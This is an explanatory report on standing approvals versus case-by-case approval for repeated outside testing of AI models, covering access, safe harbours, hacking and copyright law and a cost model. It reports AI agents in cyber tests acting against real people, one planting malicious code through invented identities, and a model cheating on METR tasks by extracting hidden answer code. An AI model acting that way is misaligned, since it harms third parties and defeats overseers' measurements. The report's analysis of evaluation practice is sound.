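# Standing approvals for repeated testing of AI systems

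## What a standing approval is and why testing AI systems needs permission

A standing approval is a single authorisation that lets a named tester repeat a defined set of tests, or a defined kind of data collection, without asking again each time, within stated limits on activity, system, place and time. Computer security, research ethics and workplace inspection all have versions of it. In AI testing the idea is new, and it mostly takes the form of contracts between AI companies and outside testers. The alternative is case-by-case approval, which requires a separate decision before each test. The better choice for a testing programme depends largely on how much can change between tests and how much harm a test could do if it went wrong.

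### What an evaluation is and who runs it

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model, usually to measure what the model can do. This is close to the definition in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the shared guidance of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The tasks can range from multiple-choice questions to breaking into a practice network, and the grader may be a program, a human expert or another AI model. In the guidance, a "testing run" is a batch of evaluations on one or more models, and a "trial" is one attempt at one item. Anyone who approves "a test" has to know which of these they are approving, since a single evaluation can contain a great many trials.

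The subjects of testing vary. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the British government's testing body looked back on its first year, lists misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, the ability of models to act on their own, and the strength of safeguards, meaning the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help. The institute used four methods:

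- Automated evaluations put questions to a model, and another model grades the answers against a marking scheme.
- Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a long task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model themselves.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as an internet search.

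The lightest automated tests take a few days. The most intensive work takes several weeks.

Developers, the companies that build the models, do much of this work on their own systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, in-house teams typically assess both what a model can do and whether its protections are adequate, and outsiders may confirm or add to their findings. These outsiders include government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their agreements with companies are voluntary, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. Independent organisations also test models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three that work with the company: the consultancy Accenture, SecureBio, and METR, a nonprofit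 that Anthropic has started to give employee-like access. Academics test models too, often with no more access than an ordinary customer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly accessible products.

Companies have their own reasons to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. Evaluators can review this material in confidence and publish their conclusions.

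### Why the same tests come round again

A test result describes one version of one system at one time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their behaviour. The AI Security Institute proposed testing again in three cases. The first is when a model overtakes the previous best, during training or after release. The second is when a developer changes a released system, for instance by adding web search or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes). The third is when somebody elsewhere discovers a new way to get more capability out of existing models or bypass their safeguards, which makes a model more dangerous even though its developer has not changed it.

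Tests are also repeated for more routine reasons. The institute periodically tested publicly available systems to get baselines for comparison with new models. Configuration errors can make a model perform below its real ability, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to investigate when their scores differ substantially from published ones, which will often mean running the test again. A result can also call for a different test. Under the tiered approach that the AI Security Institute was piloting, a surprising automated result led to manual work, and a worrying finding there led to full expert red teaming, so nobody could have known at the outset how much testing a given model would need.

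When a test is repeated, the scoring must stay the same for the results to be comparable, but the prompts may need to change. A prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is, so an evaluator who wants to measure the most each model can do has to adapt the prompts each time. This makes an approval hard to draft, because fixing every detail of the test would spoil the measurement, while allowing "tests of the same kind" could permit a very wide range of tests.

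### Three kinds of permission

Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepts in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that researchers can carry out even adversarial reviews of public-facing systems without special access. Much of the testing described above goes further, and a tester may then need the developer's consent, legal protection if the test would otherwise break the law, and clearance from their own institution.

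The developer's consent determines what the tester can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box access as letting an evaluator query a model and read its outputs, but not look inside. White-box access opens the whole system, including the model's internal calculations, and lets the evaluator fine-tune it. Only the developer of a closed model can supply an unreleased version or a copy with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) says some cyber evaluations use such copies to measure a model's underlying capability.

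Developers can refuse to have their models tested, or not offer them for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to the institute.

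Researchers who test AI systems may face legal claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract, or getting around a service's terms of use, for example by collecting data from it automatically, according to NTIA. NTIA also noted that independent researchers remained afraid of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, even though a 2021 Supreme Court decision may have narrowed it. Tests unrelated to security can have even less legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where the policy specialist Harley Geiger argued that existing law allows for security testing of software, but needs to mention risks such as bias and harmful outputs explicitly to protect people who test for them.

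A developer's consent removes part of this legal exposure, because a company can promise not to enforce its own terms. It cannot waive the rights of a copyright owner or of a stranger whose computer the test reaches, and it cannot suspend a criminal law, which requires legislation. A developer testing its own model needs nobody's consent to use it, but is still subject to the law.

The tester's own institution may also have to approve the test. Universities send research on people to an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. An automated set of chemistry questions usually wouldn't need this review, but a human uplift study normally would, and so might a test that uses personal records, such as a check for discrimination using loan applicants' data.

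Institutions can also pause their own testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. The institute resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. The developers' consent could not have covered the people the agents acted against, and nobody had asked those people for their consent.

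### One decision or many

Outside testers have mostly obtained access one engagement at a time. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say developers have considerable influence over the timing and scope of assessments and what is released afterwards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "ad hoc" in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study of arrangements that place outside evaluators inside a company. There is no commitment to repeat an assessment, and the next one may require a completely new agreement. The alternatives they discuss are periodic assessments on a fixed schedule, event-based assessments that follow an agreed trigger such as a major increase in capability, and a continuous presence.

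Those categories concern timing, while a standing approval concerns whether each test needs new permission. Tests on a monthly schedule can each require separate permission, and a standing approval can let the evaluator choose the dates. In practice, regular schedules and standing approvals will tend to go together, since regular assessments can reuse the same procedures for access and security.

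A complete standing approval has eight working parts:

- the grantor, who gives the approval, such as a developer, a minister, a regulator or an ethics committee
- the holder, meaning the evaluator whom the approval names, and sometimes individual members of staff
- the activities, meaning which tests the evaluator may run and by what methods
- the systems, meaning which models and versions, at what depth of access and with which safeguards on
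- the places, meaning the premises, computers and networks where testing may happen
- the time limit, after which the approval ends unless somebody decides to renew it
- the checks, such as logs and reports, that let the grantor see what the evaluator is doing
- the rules on withdrawal, which settle who can suspend or end the approval early and on what grounds

The activities, systems, places and people together make up the approval's scope.

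Agreements that OpenAI made in November 2026 include several of these parts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, across four areas that range from the incentives in training to the behaviour of models in use within the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement of six weeks on site, covering only OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* contains protocols for scoping, the on-site environment, oversight, disputes and publication. Both pilots are short for a standing approval, but while they last, the evaluators can presumably run repeated tests without negotiating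 a new contract for each.

"Standing approval" is not a settled term, and related terms differ slightly in meaning. A framework agreement fixes terms in advance for work that the parties will order later, so it may permit nothing until they sign an order under it. Security testers use "authorisation", and OpenAI uses "authorization boundary" for the limit around the systems that a model under test was allowed to attack. US federal agencies use "ongoing authorization" for computer systems whose approval rests, roughly, on continuous monitoring instead of a full re-examination every few years. A safe harbour is narrower. Charnock and colleagues define it as a developer's contractual commitment not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope, so it does not by itself give an evaluator the right to see an unreleased model.

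### Forty-eight tests

Suppose an independent nonprofit wants to run four tests on one developer's models every month for a year. Two concern cyberattacks: a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and a longer exercise in which the model tries to break into a simulated company network. The other two concern chemistry: a bank of questions about dangerous substances, with another model grading the answers, and a session in which a chemist asks the model to help plan a laboratory procedure. OpenAI arranged similar outside assessments for GPT-5, covering offensive cyber skills and laboratory planning among other subjects, and gave the testers secure access to early versions.

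At four tests a month, the group will run 48 tests in twelve months. It needs the developer's consent because it hopes to test models before their release. The cyber exercises also raise a legal question, since an attack that escaped the simulated network would reach somebody's real computer, and the group's board has to decide whether to accept that risk. The developer would make 48 decisions if it ruled on each test, or twelve if it ruled on each monthly run. Under a standing approval, it makes one decision for all the tests, before anybody knows what the models tested in the twelfth month will be able to do.

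## What case-by-case approval costs and what it catches

Making forty-eight decisions a year would take up the developer's staff time and keep the nonprofit waiting, but each decision would be a chance to notice that a test had become dangerous. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how carefully the staff read the later requests and how much damage one bad test could do.

### Short testing windows

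Outside evaluators often get a new model only days before its release, so a slow approval can use up much of the time for testing. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Many outside tests have no published duration, so the list may not be typical. These are some of the entries for 2025 and 2026:

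| Model | Release | Tester | Disclosed testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | about three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
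| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, and the shortest leave little time even for light testing. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that its automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and often find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

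Anthropic described two such engagements in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model. The AI Security Institute spent its three days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but cautioned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not looked at other routes to harm. Apollo Research received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. Because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial new experiments. These would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

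A standing approval would shorten only the part of the delay that comes from seeking permission. If a developer finishes a model ten days before release, the evaluator has at most ten days to test it, even with approval already in place. The disclosed testing periods don't show how much time was lost to negotiation, or therefore how much a standing approval would save. A standing approval might still help a group in Apollo's position if it also covered models already in use, because the group could then build and debug new experiments between releases.

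Longer testing also burdens developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff have to oversee the evaluators, that testing may delay the release, and that the model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

### Asking again each time

Evaluators and developers have few shared rules for negotiating. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". Charnock and colleagues suggest that the two sides could spend less time on terms by following such standards as they emerge, and that a developer could appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. A standing approval would similarly save time for a single evaluator and developer, who would agree on terms for confidentiality, security and publication once and reuse them.

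Publication terms can restrict what an evaluator reports. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

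An evaluator who needs the developer's permission again next month has a reason to avoid offending it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving several companies, METR says it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", and it asks for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should learn. A reader commented that the report's footnotes showed the limits of voluntary evaluation, since companies could leave the process silently and METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. A year's approval would weaken the pressure to avoid offending the developer for most of the year, but the pressure would return as renewal approached.

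Access can also change for reasons that have little to do with the evaluator. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute in September 2026, and a second interruption followed within weeks. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a Telegraph report that the US administration had reversed the request by 11 October.

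An evaluator can't plan a monthly series of tests around decisions like these. But a developer's standing approval wouldn't have bound the White House. At most, it could have required the companies to tell the institute that they were suspending access and when they expected to restore it.

### Results that are hard to compare

Separate agreements can give the same evaluator different access to different models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), working at the AI Security Institute, compared four models on their tendency to sabotage safety research and on whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. If GPT-5 had written in its hidden reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, they could not have seen this directly.

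Uniform access wouldn't make every result comparable. METR had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, but still couldn't get an estimate of the model's time horizon that it trusted. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

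METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. A standing approval can keep access steady from month to month, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score behaviour that the test's designers didn't expect.

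### What a fresh decision can take into account

METR's experience also supports reviewing each new model before testing it. A set of software tasks that has caused no trouble for a year may pose a different risk if the model being tested looks for weaknesses in the test environment.

The AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026 produced more detailed figures and led it to pause its riskiest work. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected it.

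Anyone deciding on a similar test that autumn would have known about the incident and the settings that had made it possible. Anthropic had also run simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the figures do not predict real-world behaviour. An approval signed at the start of the year would have reflected none of this unless somebody had reopened it.

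Case-by-case approval also lets the approver weigh risks outside the test. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, gives the reported reason for the American request, which was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That judgement depends on the particular model and moment, so no one could have written it into an agreement a year earlier.

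Still, a refusal doesn't show that anybody made such a judgement. Ticong notes that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was itself restricted to selected US organisations, and that nobody had explained why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently. Anthropic may have had a good safety reason, or a commercial or political one. Outsiders can't tell which unless whoever decides publishes the reasons.

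### Whether reviewers stay attentive

Reviewing each request separately protects people only if the reviewer reads the request properly. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with an AI agent. In its original default mode, the agent asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of prompts.

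Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command.

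Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on. Testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

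Users also responded to the constant prompts by writing permanent permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of the people actively using the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A grantor who finds 48 reviews a year tedious might informally do the same by copying last month's approval and changing the date, which would create a standing approval without the limits or monitoring of a formal one.

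These figures need some caution, and a specialist at the developer would not necessarily miss 86% of dangerous tests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing permission prompts with its automated check. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, so they had little to lose. A user may also see dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon and answer each in seconds. The nonprofit would send the developer four requests a month, each with a written description that the specialist could study.

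In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those users probably wanted a different plan, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, users seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. This supports putting real effort into one standing approval and, equally, reviewing requests separately when the reviewer sees only a few serious ones.

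Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when bad requests are rare. If one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a reviewer who handles 48 a year will see one about every two years. They will get little practice at recognising bad requests, and the evaluator's clean record will give them a reasonable excuse to read less closely.

### When separate review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is the author's illustration, and all its figures are invented:

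- n, the number of tests in a year, is 48.
- c, the cost of one separate review, is £2,000.
- C, the yearly cost of drafting and running a standing approval, is £20,000.
- m, the cost of monitoring one test under the standing approval, is £400.
- f, the share of requests that somebody should refuse, is 1%.
- r, the share of those bad requests that separate review catches, is 70%.
- s, the share that the standing approval's limits and monitoring catch, is 40%.
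- H is the loss if a bad test goes ahead.

Case-by-case approval costs n·c for the reviews, plus an expected loss of n·f·(1 − r)·H from the bad tests that get through. A standing approval costs C + n·m, plus an expected loss of n·f·(1 − s)·H. Subtracting one total from the other and dividing by n shows that separate review is the better choice when

f·H·(r − s) > c − C/n − m.

With these figures, separate review costs £96,000 a year and the standing approval costs £39,200. For the extra £56,800, separate review catches an average of 0.144 more bad tests a year, or about one every seven years. Separate review is worth the extra money only if one bad test would cost more than about £394,000.

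The threshold moves a great deal when f and r change. The table keeps s at 40% and gives the value of H above which separate review is the better choice:

| Share of requests that are bad (f) | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £11.8 million | £3.9 million | £2.4 million |
| 1% | £1.2 million | £394,000 | £237,000 |
| 5% | £237,000 | £79,000 | £47,000 |

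If reviewers catch 40% or less, there is no threshold, because separate review then costs more without catching more. Their catch rate could plausibly fall that low. If their attention dropped as steeply as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, a 70% catch rate would fall to about 21%.

One approval doesn't have to cover all four of the nonprofit's tests. Suppose a bad run of the chemistry question bank would cost £50,000, while an attack that escaped from the simulated company network would cost £5 million. If the developer already has a standing approval for the other tests, it pays the £20,000 in any case, so taking one kind of test out of the approval costs an extra £1,600 per test, or £19,200 a year for twelve tests. Separate review would prevent an average loss of £180,000 a year from the network exercises and £1,800 from the question bank. The developer should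 therefore leave the question bank under the standing approval and decide on each network exercise separately. The reviewer would then have twelve requests a year to read, which should help them stay alert.

Reviewing the network exercises separately would still be worthwhile if reviewers caught only 50% of bad requests, because it would prevent an average loss of £60,000. If only one request in a thousand were bad, it would prevent an average loss of £18,000, slightly less than it costs. Large losses can therefore justify separate review even when reviewers are mediocre, but not when bad requests are extremely rare or when reviewers do no better than monitoring.

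The formula leaves out the value of useful tests that reviewers wrongly refuse or that never happen because the answer comes too late. Adding £3,000 to the cost of each review for delay would raise the original threshold from £394,000 to about £1.4 million. H should also include losses to third parties, such as the owner of a computer that an escaped attack reaches, because a developer that counts only its own losses will review too little. The formula also omits the risk that a standing approval can repeat a mistake, since a badly drafted clause that permits a dangerous test once will permit it again.

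Reviewers also can't easily tell in advance which tests are seriously risky. Most would have considered METR's software tasks routine until a model began exploiting the test environment. A developer that sorts tests only by subject, with cyber tests in one group and question banks in the other, could give standing approval to a dangerous combination of test and model.

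## Who can give approval and what it protects the tester from

However well a developer sorts its tests, its approval binds only the developer. Other permissions have to come from other people, and each has its own limits:

| Who gives permission | What the permission can cover | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of its models, accounts and computers, including use that its terms forbid | Other people's systems and rights, and crimes that do not depend on its consent |
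| Owner of another computer or network | Tests on that computer or network | Use of the model |
| Tester's university or employer | Work by its own staff, and research on people once an ethics committee agrees | Everything outside the institution |
| Minister with a statutory power | Acts that would otherwise be particular crimes | Use of the developer's model |
| Prosecutors, through a published policy | A promise not to bring certain charges | Private lawsuits, and later changes of policy |

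One test can need approval from several parties. If the nonprofit builds its simulated company network on rented cloud computers, the developer can approve the use of the model, but only the cloud company can approve practice attacks on its machines. Nobody can consent on behalf of strangers, such as the people AI agents acted against in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test.

### Terms that forbid testing

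Many testers begin as customers, under terms they did not negotiate. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a prominent law school that was about to license a start-up's new AI platform. The licence barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, even though the school employed experts in AI governance and had a standing AI committee. The two sides removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest it may have been standard wording in the vendor's contract, in which case other customers may have signed it without noticing.

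A US federal agency could not have accepted that licence so easily. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, requires them to measure, monitor and evaluate the AI they use. Their contracts must allow them to test tools for public-facing or high-stakes work. A buyer's duty to test therefore limits what a seller can forbid, but it doesn't help an outside evaluator who isn't a buyer.

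The terms for ordinary users can be just as restrictive. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Terms for popular systems prohibited much of what outside safety researchers do, including using "jailbreaks", which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Companies often enforced these terms loosely, so researchers could not tell what would get them into trouble. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator plagiarised existing work. It gave no warning or refunds, and the cost to the artist soon reached hundreds of dollars.

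This evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter, who call their sample imperfect. The sample leaves out researchers whom the terms had already deterred, so the evidence could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

Some companies run researcher access programmes, which give selected outsiders permissions that the public terms do not. Longpre and colleagues write that applicants to some of these programmes never heard back, and that many researchers believed knowing somebody at the company helped. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. OpenAI vets the applicants, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Membership may last, but the network is closer to a standing list of testers than to a standing approval, because OpenAI commissions each engagement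 and chooses who takes part.

### Safe harbours

In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. Almost a year after the pledge, few of the companies had lived up to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

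Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments and drafted wording for both. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The company agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to waive its terms of use for that research, and to make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for circumventing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

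The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, offers an appeal against suspensions, and restores wrongly suspended accounts. The researchers test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

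How well a safe harbour protects a tester depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research in which each company reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Longpre and colleagues regard removing that discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Otherwise, a company could withdraw its protection after reading an embarrassing result, when the researcher would need it most.

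A safe harbour lets anyone start testing, whereas a standing approval covers only testers the developer has chosen beforehand. Under a safe harbour, the company or a court checks afterwards whether the tester followed the rules. A safe harbour therefore suits public models, where a company cannot predict who will find a flaw.

A standing approval still needs to include the same promises to the evaluator. Otherwise, an automated misuse filter could shut down a nonprofit evaluator's account halfway through a chemistry test that the developer had approved.

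Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues) repeated the 2024 finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

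In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a more general version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised and to refrain from legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that they also agree to support researchers who face third-party claims over authorised research. These promises are close to the 2024 wording, but they bind only organisations that choose to adopt the framework.

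According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, good-faith security research means testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and researchers should do only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. These terms suit a search for a single bug, but they fit the nonprofit's work badly because measuring how well a model plans a laboratory procedure requires many attempts and may turn up no vulnerability.

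### Hacking and copyright law

Whether a developer's consent protects a tester from prosecution depends on how the law defines the crime. Hacking laws generally forbid access without authorisation, so consent to tests on the developer's own computers removes an essential part of the offence. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control access to the program or data nor the consent of someone with that right.

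In 2022, the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge, for example, may involve no security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies from suing under the Act, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

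British testers have less legal protection. The Computer Misuse Act contained no defence for good-faith research when Parliament passed it, and security researchers have campaigned for one for years. A UK evaluator therefore has more reason to get the system owner's written consent and to make sure it describes the test accurately.

Testers also face a risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and Longpre and colleagues warned that AI developers might use it against researchers who bypass a model's protections. Wilful violations for commercial advantage can be crimes. Campaigners asked for an exemption for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, after the US Copyright Office concluded that researchers' difficulties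 came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and that an exemption would not solve them. The decision left companies to deal with account suspensions and terms of use.

UK copyright law is more generous on one point, because it lets a researcher with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, even if a contract forbids it. The rule covers only copying, so it does not entitle anyone to a model, an account or a version with its safeguards off.

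### Tests that could produce illegal images

The developer's consent is no defence to some crimes. In the UK it is an offence to make or possess an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A tester who asks an image model for such material to test its safeguards may commit the offence if the safeguards fail. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked or whether a fix had succeeded.

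Reporting a failure can also be a crime, because the evidence itself may be illegal to hold or submit. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance on such evidence. The paper's own reporting form starts with a question about child abuse material. It directs people who answer yes to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material itself.

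Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) are the UK's answer. They set up a route to protection with several steps:

1. The Secretary of State makes regulations that provide a defence to listed offences. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the draft.
2. The Secretary of State authorises a person to carry out "technology testing activities", and may attach conditions.
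3. The authorised person runs the tests.
4. If prosecutors charge that person with one of the listed offences, the person can rely on the defence.

The definition of "technology testing activities" has two branches. The first covers investigating whether somebody may have made or adapted a technology, such as a suspicious image generator, to create prohibited material. The second covers testing whether a technology could be used to create it, which includes testing a general-purpose model from a respectable company. Both branches extend to technology that helps somebody else create the material, and to activities "in connection with" the testing, which would plausibly include storing the outputs and showing them to a colleague for grading. The definition does not limit the number of tests, so one authorisation could support a testing programme that runs for years.

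For England and Wales, the offences listed in section 112 include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, publishing obscene articles, sharing intimate images, and creating fake intimate images of adults. The list also includes a new offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, possessing or supplying an image generator for child abuse material. The published Act still marks this new offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

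Scotland and Northern Ireland have matching lists. The government told the House of Lords that it was creating equivalent offences there to take a unified approach across the United Kingdom (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers can change the lists by further regulations. None of the lists contains a computer-misuse or terrorism offence, so an authorisation under section 111 would not cover the nonprofit's cyber exercises or a test of whether a model writes terrorist manuals.

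The regulations may let the Secretary of State impose conditions and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also make breaching a condition a crime punishable only by a fine, and let the government charge fees to recover its costs. A tester who goes beyond the authorisation altogether would lose the defence and could face prison for the original offence. Whether a tester would also lose the defence by breaking a minor condition depends on how ministers write the regulations.

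All of these provisions are optional. Section 111 requires no conditions or expiry date, so ministers could authorise a tester indefinitely. By contrast, under the same part of the Act, a registered sex offender who needs police permission to apply for identity documents in a new name gets an authorisation that lasts one year, and can appeal if the police refuse or cancel it. Section 111 gives no right of appeal, though ministers could provide for one, and for a time limit, in the regulations or the conditions.

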